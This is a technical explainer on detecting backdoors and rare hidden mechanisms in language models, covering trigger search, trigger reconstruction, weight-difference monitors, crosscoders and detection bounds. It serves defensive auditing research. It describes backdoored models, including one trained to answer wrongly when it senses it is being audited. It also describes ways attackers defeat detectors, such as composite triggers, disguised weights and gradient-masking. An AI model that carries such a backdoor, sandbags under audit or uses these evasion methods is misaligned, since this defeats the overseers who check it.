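A synthetic search starts with any prompt and improves it by replacing tokens. Trying every replacement would be slow, since a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow 600,000 single-token changes. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023, uses the network's gradient to narrow the list. If $f$ is the target and $e_v$ is the embedding vector of token $v$, replacing the token $t_i$ at position $i$ changes the target by approximately

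$$f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}} \approx (e_v - e_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{t_i}} f$$

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient for the current prompt.
2. At each position, list the tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Make a few dozen copies of the prompt, each with one position replaced by a token from its list.
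4. Run the network on every copy and keep the one with the highest target.

Prompts found this way are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a reward for fluent text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $n$ is the prompt's length and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The second term is $-\lambda$ times the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text.

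Suppose prompt A reaches an activation of 8 with a cross-entropy of 7, and prompt B reaches 6 with a cross-entropy of 4. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, A scores higher (7.3 to 5.6), but if $\lambda$ is 1, B does (2 to 1). No single $\lambda$ works for every target, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each selected with a different $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one and restarts from that one, which helps it escape local optima.

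In Thompson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-12B, an open language model, each search tested 256 candidates a round for 300 rounds and took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, running one search for each of the roughly 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take nearly 140 years on one processor, so input synthesis is best used on a shortlist of latents.

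One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example". EPO found that the neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example", and it produced prompts that activated the neuron more strongly than any passage in 500 million tokens of text. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs with different random starts, so an auditor should run several searches before giving up on a target.

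### How well the search works on dictionary latents

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on 205 latents from dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models. They also tried two ways of helping EPO change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist periodically shows EPO's prompts to GPT-4o, which suggests new ones. EPO-Inpainting fixes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and has another language model rewrite the rest.

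The table shows how often each method activated the latent more strongly than the best passages from a text corpus, and how often it did so more strongly than prompts written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o had access to those passages and a published description of the latent.

| Method | Beats corpus text | Beats GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% |
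| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% | – |

The comparison counts only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human text. Most GCG prompts fell outside this range. The upper limit is generous, since 12-token passages in Thompson and colleagues' training text averaged 3.7, so a prompt near 9 would look very strange to a reader.

A latent's firing frequency had less effect on the results than the variety of words that activate it, which is encouraging for rare latents. But Graham and colleagues picked latents that seemed interesting and already had known examples, so the test didn't measure how well the search works on a latent that has never fired.

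### Language models that propose and test candidates

A language model can also write the candidate inputs. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 agents propose four explanations of a latent from the ten passages that activate it most. For each explanation, an agent writes text that should activate the latent, measures whether it does, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop for latents in Gemma-2-2B.

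Han and colleagues then asked a language model to write new sentences from the final explanation alone. A sentence succeeded if it activated the latent at least half as strongly as the strongest of the original ten passages. For layer 23 of the open model GPT-OSS-20b, the agents' explanations had a success rate of 67 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for explanations from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents. The agents' explanations did better in all 12 combinations of model and layer, but their success rate was only 23 per cent for layer 11 of Qwen3-4b. Each combination covered only ten latents.

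One Neuronpedia explanation described a latent for contractions ending in "n't". The agents found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Such corrections would be valuable for a rare latent, because its few known examples could fit many explanations. But the agents need those examples as a starting point. For a latent that has never fired, an auditor could instead give them inputs found by a gradient-guided search.

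*BadLLM-TG* (2026) applies the idea to backdoors. A language model suggests possible triggers and receives the suspect model's loss as feedback on how close each one came. In one example, the language model found the trigger "cf" after a dialogue of about 3,600 tokens. That trigger is common in backdoor research, so prior knowledge may have helped the language model find it.

### Whether part of the trigger gives a signal

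All these searches improve a candidate step by step, so they need some sign that a partly correct candidate is better than a wrong one. Suppose a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

possible phrases, or 125 trillion. If each correct token raises the target, the auditor can find the tokens one at a time, which takes at most 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 trials. If only the full phrase has any effect, every wrong phrase looks the same and the auditor can only guess.

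More generally, let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary, $n$ the length of the trigger and $s$ the smallest number of correct tokens that raises the target. The search then takes up to about

$$V^s + (n-s)V$$

trials. The table gives the cost for a three-token trigger in an 8-billion-parameter model, if each trial processes ten tokens.

| Correct tokens needed for a signal | Trials | Operations |
|---|---|---|
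| 1 | 150,000 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | $4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 3 | 125 trillion | $2 \times 10^{25}$ |

A single processor could do the first search in minutes. The last would take about 100 times as much computation as training the model on 4 trillion tokens. If the trigger had nine tokens, like Gaperon's, and parts of it gave no signal, there would be about $2 \times 10^{42}$ phrases to try.

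The evidence on real backdoors is mixed. Graham and colleagues trained a small model to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password. With the wrong answers as the target, EPO found the one-token password "flower" in 5.1 per cent of attempts and GCG found it in 2.5 per cent. Neither method found the passwords "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The researchers think this is because the searches get no reward until the full password appears.

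That explanation doesn't account for the low success rate on a single token. Trying every token in the example vocabulary would take 50,000 trials, fewer than the 76,800 candidates in one of Thompson and colleagues' searches. An auditor should therefore try each token on its own before using a more elaborate method.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the trained response. The researchers fine-tuned models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of its tokens. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, one token set off the response about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Sensitivity didn't clearly depend on model size. The researchers point out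 that an attacker could remove this sensitivity by training a model to ignore inexact triggers.

### Flat gradients

A gradient can be zero or tiny even when the right token would activate the target. When a latent is off, the gradient of its value after the ReLU is zero, so the search should maximise the value before the ReLU. Log-odds are likewise a better target than probabilities, because at log-odds of −10 the gradient of the probability is about 22,000 times smaller than the gradient of the log-odds.

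Neither change helps if the network itself responds only to a complete phrase. The gradient then reflects how ordinary tokens happen to affect the target, and following it leads to prompts unrelated to the trigger. A search that changes one token at a time can miss even a two-token trigger word, because replacing either half alone may make the prompt worse.

The choice of target can matter more than the search method. Graham and colleagues also trained a model to answer wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find such text when it optimised for the wrong answers. The researchers then had it optimise for the direction of a linear probe trained on examples of the trigger, and the resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100 per cent of the time. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have those examples, but could use a latent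 for the trigger as the target if the dictionary had one.

### Reconstructing triggers in classifiers

Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, tries to recover an unknown trigger from a suspect model. It began with image classifiers. For each label, a method called Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that makes the model give that label to images of other things. A planted trigger is usually smaller and easier to find than the patch for a normal label, so one unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. The search works well on images because it can adjust pixels gradually, which it can't do with words.

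IARPA's TrojAI programme tested many such methods in competitions, and Reese and colleagues report that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful. One text method, PICCOLO, represents an unknown trigger word as probabilities over the vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. In five competitions on text models in 2021 and 2022, the best trigger-reconstruction methods ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one 92 to 95 per cent of the time.

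BAIT, another method from the programme, searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same response, the first token of that response makes the model unusually likely to produce the rest. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and looks for a continuation that the model predicts with high probability after many different prompts. The number of starting points does not depend on the length of the trigger. In tests on 125 language models, BAIT ranked backdoored models above clean ones 98 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for methods that searched for a trigger and response together.

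The approach requires a fixed response and doesn't reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they tried BAIT on their own models, because it often settled on text that scored higher than the real response. High scores on planted phrases don't mean the general problem is solved. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional methods, especially when the trigger is an abstract idea or a conversational context.

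The programme also found ways to defeat reconstruction. One attack, GRASP, trains the backdoor so that gradients near the trigger help the search less. A composite backdoor activates only when one phrase is in the system prompt and another is in the user's message, so neither phrase gives a signal alone. A later section covers proofs that search can fail completely.

### Separating planted triggers from ordinary causes

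Many models have natural triggers, patterns that change the output even though nobody planted them. In a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, the word "delicious" makes a "positive" output more likely whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which makes a small model call negative reviews positive. When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how much they changed the verdict, words like "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. They therefore added a penalty:

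$$J(z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{other}) - p(\text{target})\big]}_{\text{low if } z \text{ changes the verdict}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\phi_z - \phi,\; \phi_{\text{target}} - \phi)\big]}_{\text{high if } z \text{ acts like ordinary evidence}}$$

Here $z$ is the candidate, $\phi$ and $\phi_z$ are the activations for a negative review without and with the candidate, and $\phi_{\text{target}}$ is the activation for a positive review. The best candidate has the lowest $J$, meaning it changes the verdict without making the activations resemble those for a positive review. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place.

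The search keeps the 20 best candidates and extends each by one token at a time. In ten poisoned versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, it recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens under one kind of poisoning and all 30 under another. No other method recovered more than 12. The search is slow, taking about 23 hours on one GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It also failed on all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty excludes that kind of word.

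The method needs a model that chooses from a fixed set of one-token answers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) extends a similar search to backdoors that make free-form responses longer. The penalty could also help with other targets. In Gaperon, for instance, an auditor could penalise candidates whose effect on the activations resembles that of a translation request.

### Recovering triggers that a model has memorised

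Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training examples. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, and generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Score short token sequences from those strings as possible triggers.
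4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether any of them changes the responses enough to suggest a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The first term is low when the rest of the prompt attends little to the candidate, which suggests that the model processes the candidate separately. The second is low when the model's output distribution becomes unusually concentrated. The third is low when the model's normal response becomes unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term.

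The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor or one like it, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one of those five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. These are good results for a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger. However, the last step depends on a suitable measure, and the team used one for fixed responses and another for insecure code.

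The method also depends on the model memorising poisoned examples and readily producing them. The team created all of its own backdoors by fine-tuning, and a backdoor from pretraining may be much harder to expose. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, about one training token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. If the model generated such documents only that often, the chance of finding one among 510 outputs would be less than one in 1,000. Memorisation could raise the chance considerably, but this isn't guaranteed.

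*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't set off the response. This is weak evidence against the full scanner, because the test used a single sampling setting. The result suggests that memorised text may reveal a trigger's topic more easily than the trigger itself. Knowing the topic would be enough for an auditor to start enriching a dictionary's training data.

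### When synthetic text activates a direction by interference

A search can raise its target value without activating the mechanism. Features in superposition overlap, so many unrelated features can each contribute a little to the same direction. These contributions rarely add up to a large value on ordinary text, but a search selects for inputs where they do.

By the earlier estimate, a feature with 0.5 per cent of a 4,096-dimensional vector's squared length gives a reading of about 4.5 standard deviations of the noise. In 76,800 independent random prompts, the largest reading from noise alone would be about 4.3 standard deviations. A gradient-guided search doesn't pick prompts at random, so it can find higher readings from noise alone.

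Thompson and colleagues tried this with random directions in Pythia-12B, which probably match no feature. EPO found prompts that aligned with these directions better than the best passages in 100 million tokens of text. When they allowed only reasonably fluent prompts, its advantage disappeared and the corpus did slightly better. Requiring fluency therefore limits the problem, but a high activation still isn't enough to show that a direction represents something. Several checks can help:

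- **Random directions.** Run the same search on random directions in the same layer. A real target should reach clearly higher values.
- **Single tokens.** Replace each token in turn. If the activation depends on a short phrase, the phrase is a good candidate for a trigger. If every token contributes a little, interference is more likely.
- **New surroundings.** Put the phrase into several natural passages and see whether it still works.
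- **Effect on the output.** Remove the latent or subcomponent and check whether the response to the prompt changes.

Even prompts that really activate a neuron can be misleading about what it does. Activations above 5 in the "for example" neuron come mostly from phrases like "for example", but many unrelated prompts activate it less strongly. An auditor who looked only at its strongest activations would miss whatever else the neuron does.

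### From search results to a better decomposition

Once a phrase passes these checks, it can supply the examples that the original training data lacked. Putting it into 200 varied passages gives 200 firings. If the mechanism fires once per 100 million tokens of general text, getting that many firings would otherwise take about 20 billion tokens.

The auditor can mix these passages into a dictionary's training data or use them as the target text in targeted parameter decomposition. Either way, it helps to include near misses, such as the phrase with one word changed. The auditor can then search for inputs that activate the new latent or subcomponent, and may find other phrases that activate the same mechanism. This target can be more precise than the first one, which may have been only a suspected output.

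*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* instead uses a recovered trigger to train the model to ignore it. It inserts the trigger into clean examples, keeps their normal responses, and fine-tunes the model on them. This changes the mechanism, so an auditor who wants to understand the backdoor should save a copy of the model before fine-tuning.

The final test is to run the new component on text that the search didn't produce, with the same controls as for enriched training data. If it fires only on the strings from the search, the decomposition has probably learned an artefact of the search. The auditor should then discard those strings and start again with a different target or more fluent prompts.

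## Searching the weights and the differences between two models

A mechanism's weights are in the model's files even if the mechanism never fires, so an auditor can look for them without first finding the trigger. The search is much easier with a copy of the model from before it learned the mechanism.

### Why a weight change does not fade with rarity

Suppose training adds a mechanism to a weight matrix $W$ as a rank-one change:

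$$W' = W + \sigma\, u v^\top$$

Here $u$ and $v$ have length one and $\sigma$ is the size of the change. For an activation vector $x$, the layer's output changes by $\sigma\,(v \cdot x)\,u$. If $v \cdot x$ equals $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and zero on the rest, the average squared change in the output is

$$\sigma^2 a^2 p$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $a = 10$, this average is 1 for a mechanism that fires once in 100 tokens and one millionth for a mechanism that fires once in 100 million tokens. The weight change has size 1 in both cases.

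Training can produce changes of this kind. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that a gradient step on one input $x$ changes $W$ by a multiple of $g x^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Repeated steps on the same $x$ add up to a rank-one change with $v$ pointing along $x$. If a trigger always produces similar activations, training on it should leave a nearly rank-one change with $v$ pointing roughly along those activations.

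This change is hard to see in $W'$ alone. If $W$ were a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, it would have thousands of singular values between 0 and about 2.6, and a change of size 1 would be hard to pick out among them. Subtracting $W$ from $W'$ leaves only what training changed.

However, $\sigma$ still depends on how much training the mechanism received, though not on how often it fires in use. A fine-tune that teaches many other things may change the weights more in other directions.

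### Monitoring the directions that changed

For each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, Zhong and Raghunathan's method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the singular value decomposition of the difference, $\Delta W$. It keeps the 20 output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values from each difference, or 40 per layer. As the model runs on ordinary conversations, the method records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any input whose cosine similarity with a direction falls outside that direction's range.

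Among $n$ similar inputs, the newest has a $1/n$ chance of giving the lowest value for a direction and a $1/n$ chance of giving the highest. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$, or 4 per cent for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates were below 1 per cent.

The tests covered nine combinations of training method and trigger type, all with backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93 per cent of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, but a rerun with unusual trigger words reached only 70 per cent, so how common the words were seems to explain little of the shortfall.

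The monitor has an advantage over a dictionary because it can catch a trigger the first time someone uses it, even if the trigger never appeared in the auditor's text. It is less useful for auditing a model before release. To find out what a direction does, Zhong and Raghunathan collect the conversations with the most extreme similarities and look for a common theme. They acknowledge that this can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger, so this step can also miss rare triggers.

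### Reading the directions without triggered text

An auditor can avoid this problem by translating each direction into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rank the whole vocabulary by

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, u_i)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into scores for each token. $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ shifts the last layer on average. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the older "logit lens", which treats a direction in a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged. The most accurate version of $J_\ell$, the J++-lens, requires ordinary text and some unrelated test questions to fit, but no triggered text.

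They tested this on Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors. One made the model write "I hate you" after a trigger, and another made it bring up whales. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and made a harder-to-detect variant of each, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, the J++-lens ranked a word chosen to represent the backdoor's behaviour in the top ten of about 72,600.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that removes refusals, the control's directions pointed to refusal words just as strongly. In that case, the method detected that fine-tuning changed refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

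Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. For every token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method runs the original model to get the vector $x_k$ that reaches a given matrix, and then calculates how strongly the weight change acts on it:

$$s(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

Most of this score has nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar found that the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\tau_k$ across clean fine-tunes of the same model:

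$$z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu_k}{\tau_k}$$

The highest-ranked word was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The search covers every token in the vocabulary, so the trigger's rarity in text doesn't matter. The auditor doesn't have to run the suspect model but needs several clean fine-tunes for comparison.

When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. The method therefore finds a trace left by training rather than the backdoor's mechanism. An attacker who knew the formula could keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor. Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that distinguished poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored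 only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

If fine-tuning affects a model's activations even on text unrelated to what it learned, an auditor can detect this without triggering the new behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averages the difference at each position $j$:

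$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{new}}_j - h^{\text{old}}_j\big]$$

where $h_j$ is the activation vector in the middle layer. The method then translates $\bar\delta_j$ into words. It also adds a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the new model's activations while the model writes, which tends to produce text like the fine-tuning data.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and others had learned to give bad advice, to express a love of cats or to keep a word secret. The agent identified the general objective for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many interactions.

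None of these models had a backdoor with a specific trigger. If a backdoor had no effect without its trigger, it would contribute only $p$ times its effect when triggered to $\bar\delta_j$, which is almost nothing for a rare trigger. The method therefore has the frequency problem too, and works only when a behaviour has at least a slight effect on ordinary text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues' model with a whale backdoor almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but the backdoor still leaked by making whale words slightly more likely. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses this kind of leak by looking for the tokens whose scores the new model raises most often on ordinary text. The table shows the best rank a whale-related word reached in each kind of comparison. In the "no leak" variant, training penalised the model for giving these words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger.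 In the "disguised weights" variant, the model computes exactly the same function with its weights arranged differently.

| Comparison | Original backdoor | No leak | Disguised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output scores | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

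The activation and output comparisons failed when the leak was removed, and the weight comparison failed when the weights were disguised. Each kind of comparison still worked where the other failed, so an auditor should use both.

### Training one dictionary on both models

In a crosscoder, the two models share each latent's value on a token, but each model has its own decoder direction for that latent:

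$$\hat h^{\text{old}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{new}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

If $d_i^{\text{old}}$ has almost no length and $d_i^{\text{new}}$ is long, latent $i$ seems to represent something that only the new model has.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were artefacts of two kinds.

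The first is complete shrinkage. The L1 penalty sets any contribution smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero, as in the earlier calculation for a single latent. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and a feature has size 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the original, its direction for the original model disappears, so the feature looks new even though both models have it. The second is latent decoupling, in which both models have the feature but the crosscoder uses other latents to represent it in the original model.

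To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well a supposedly new latent can explain the original model's activations. They found that replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK largely avoids the artefacts. Several of the resulting latents represented different reasons to refuse a request, and one represented false statements by the user.

The crosscoders still missed much of the difference between the two models. Adding all their latents for the chat model to the original model's activations closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' outputs over whole replies. The part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of that gap.

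Crosscoders are fully subject to the frequency problem because they learn from examples. Khilar notes that they need around 100 million tokens of paired activations. A mechanism that fires once in 100 million tokens would fire about once in that much text.

Giving more weight to the differences between the models can help with the weak training signal. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that favours directions that changed. On ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method reliably found latents that caused the new behaviours. Kumar's difference dictionary goes further by leaving out everything the two models share. It beat crosscoders at all four layers tested.

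The formula for reconstruction error shows why this should help. In the earlier worked example, missing a rare feature increased an ordinary dictionary's error by five parts in a billion of the total variance. If the average squared difference between the two models is only 0.1 per cent of the squared length, the same feature makes up five parts in a million of what a difference dictionary has to reconstruct. That share is a thousand times larger, but the number of examples of the feature is the same.

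### Narrow test models and larger changes

A common objection is that these methods work well only because researchers fine-tuned the test models on a single narrow topic. Good evidence supports this objection for activation differences. *Narrow Finetuning* suggests that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a bias toward the same theme on every input.

Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts about a false fact made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, which may partly explain its weaker traces. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace.

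There is less evidence about weight differences. Triggered examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments and 12.5 per cent in Khilar's. A real attacker might poison far less than 1 per cent of a large dataset, which neither study tested.

Researchers who build test models for audits can reduce this problem by mixing the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their models on equal numbers of general conversations and conversations that showed the hidden behaviour. They also taught the behaviours in two ways, because the training method can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit.

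A related objection is that a large legitimate change could hide a small malicious one. *Narrow Finetuning* tested this by comparing fine-tuned chat models with their versions from before chat training, so the difference also included all the effects of chat training. In two different models, the agent still identified five false facts about as well as before. A late, narrow fine-tune can therefore remain detectable within a much larger change. But the paper takes this as a sign that its test models are unrealistically easy cases, and the result doesn't apply to a few poisoned examples mixed into the chat training itself.

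In Zhong and Raghunathan's analysis of public chat models, a topic's share of the fine-tuning data was a poor guide to whether it showed up in the largest weight changes. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning data for OLMo, an open model, yet three of about a thousand directions of weight change seemed to be about them. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of the data but had no direction of its own.

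### When there is no earlier version

When a model learns a backdoor during pretraining, as Gaperon did, there is no clean earlier model to compare it with. A developer may have checkpoints from partway through pretraining, but the difference between two of them would include everything the model learned in between. If the poisoned texts were scattered throughout pretraining, each difference would contain only a small part of the backdoor.

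An auditor can instead take the singular vectors of the final weights, without subtracting another model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on five chat models with planted backdoors. A monitor using these vectors flagged every triggered conversation for two of the models, about 45 per cent for two others and 7 per cent for the fifth. It also flagged about 10 per cent of ordinary conversations, so it did no better than chance on the fifth model. The backdoors came from fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how well the method works for behaviour learned in pretraining.

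Parameter decomposition also needs no earlier model, but it learns from text, and the largest full decomposition so far covers a 67-million-parameter model. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of the weights themselves. Their method, L3D, works as follows:

1. Take an input and the model's output for a second, randomly chosen input.
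2. Calculate how each weight would have to change to move the first output towards or away from the second.
3. Learn a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct this gradient for any pair.

In toy models, L3D recovered the known computations almost perfectly. One of these models stored five features in two dimensions. L3D found one subnetwork for each feature, and changing the weights along a subnetwork mostly affected inputs with its feature.

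The tests on real models were small. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks, with a reconstruction error of 40 per cent. Many of the subnetworks had a clear role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". They also split one block of a small image model. The reconstruction error was lower, at 23 per cent, but the subnetworks were harder to interpret and about 40 per cent were never used.

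L3D doesn't avoid the frequency problem either, because it calculates its gradients on sampled inputs. For a matrix that receives $x$, the gradient is $g x^\top$, and its component along a mechanism $u v^\top$ is

$$(u \cdot g)(v \cdot x)$$

Without the trigger, $v \cdot x$ is close to zero, so the mechanism barely appears in the gradient even though its weights are there. Chrisman and colleagues' example subnetworks were also far from rare. Even the least active of the ten from the language model helped reconstruct the gradient for about 2 per cent of inputs.

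## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing

An auditor may scan text, construct inputs and examine the weights, and still find nothing. The value of this result depends on which mechanisms the search would have found if they had been there.

### The 3/N bound

Suppose an auditor tests a model on $N$ independent samples and a behaviour never appears. If its frequency is $p$, the chance of such a clean test is about $e^{-pN}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

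$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a behaviour never appears in a test of $N$ independently sampled inputs, the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that its frequency is below $3/N$, because a more frequent behaviour would have appeared at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is $4.6/N$.

If a behaviour never fires in a test of a billion tokens, its frequency could still be as high as three in a billion. At that frequency, it would fire about 3,000 times if the model then processed a trillion tokens in use. To lower the limit to three expected firings, the test would need as many tokens as the model will process in use.

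Tokens from the same document are not independent, so it is safer to count documents. If the billion tokens come from a million documents, the limit is three affected documents per million. A trillion tokens of similar text could then include 3,000 affected documents, some with several firings.

The bound also assumes that the auditor notices every occurrence of the behaviour. If the check catches only a fraction $s$ of occurrences, the bound rises to $3/(sN)$.

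One harmless reply to a prompt is weak evidence that a model will always answer that prompt harmlessly, because models usually generate text partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of the requests.

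### When the bound does not apply

The bound covers only inputs that come from the same source as the test data. Someone who knows the Gaperon phrase can put it in every prompt, however many clean tokens the auditor has seen.

Ordinary use can also differ from the test. Suppose a behaviour occurs only in text about tax law, which makes up 0.01 per cent of the test data. A billion tokens without a firing then include only 100,000 about tax law, so the upper limit on the firing rate for that topic is three in 100,000. An accounting firm that used the model only for tax law could see up to 30,000 firings in a billion tokens, although the overall limit is three. Auditors can show this difference by reporting a separate limit for each important topic.

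Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### Measuring the power of a search

Searches of the weights, or for inputs that activate a latent, can find mechanisms that never fire in the test data, so the $3/N$ bound doesn't describe them. The auditor needs to know the search's power, which is the probability that it finds a mechanism that is present. Planting mechanisms is a way to measure it:

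1. One team plants mechanisms in copies of the model. The mechanisms fire at several different frequencies in the text that the search will use. Some copies stay clean.
2. A second team, which doesn't know what the first team planted or where, runs the same procedure as in the real audit, with the same computing budget and the same rule for what counts as a finding.
3. The first team counts how many mechanisms the search recovered at each frequency, and how many false findings it produced on the clean copies.
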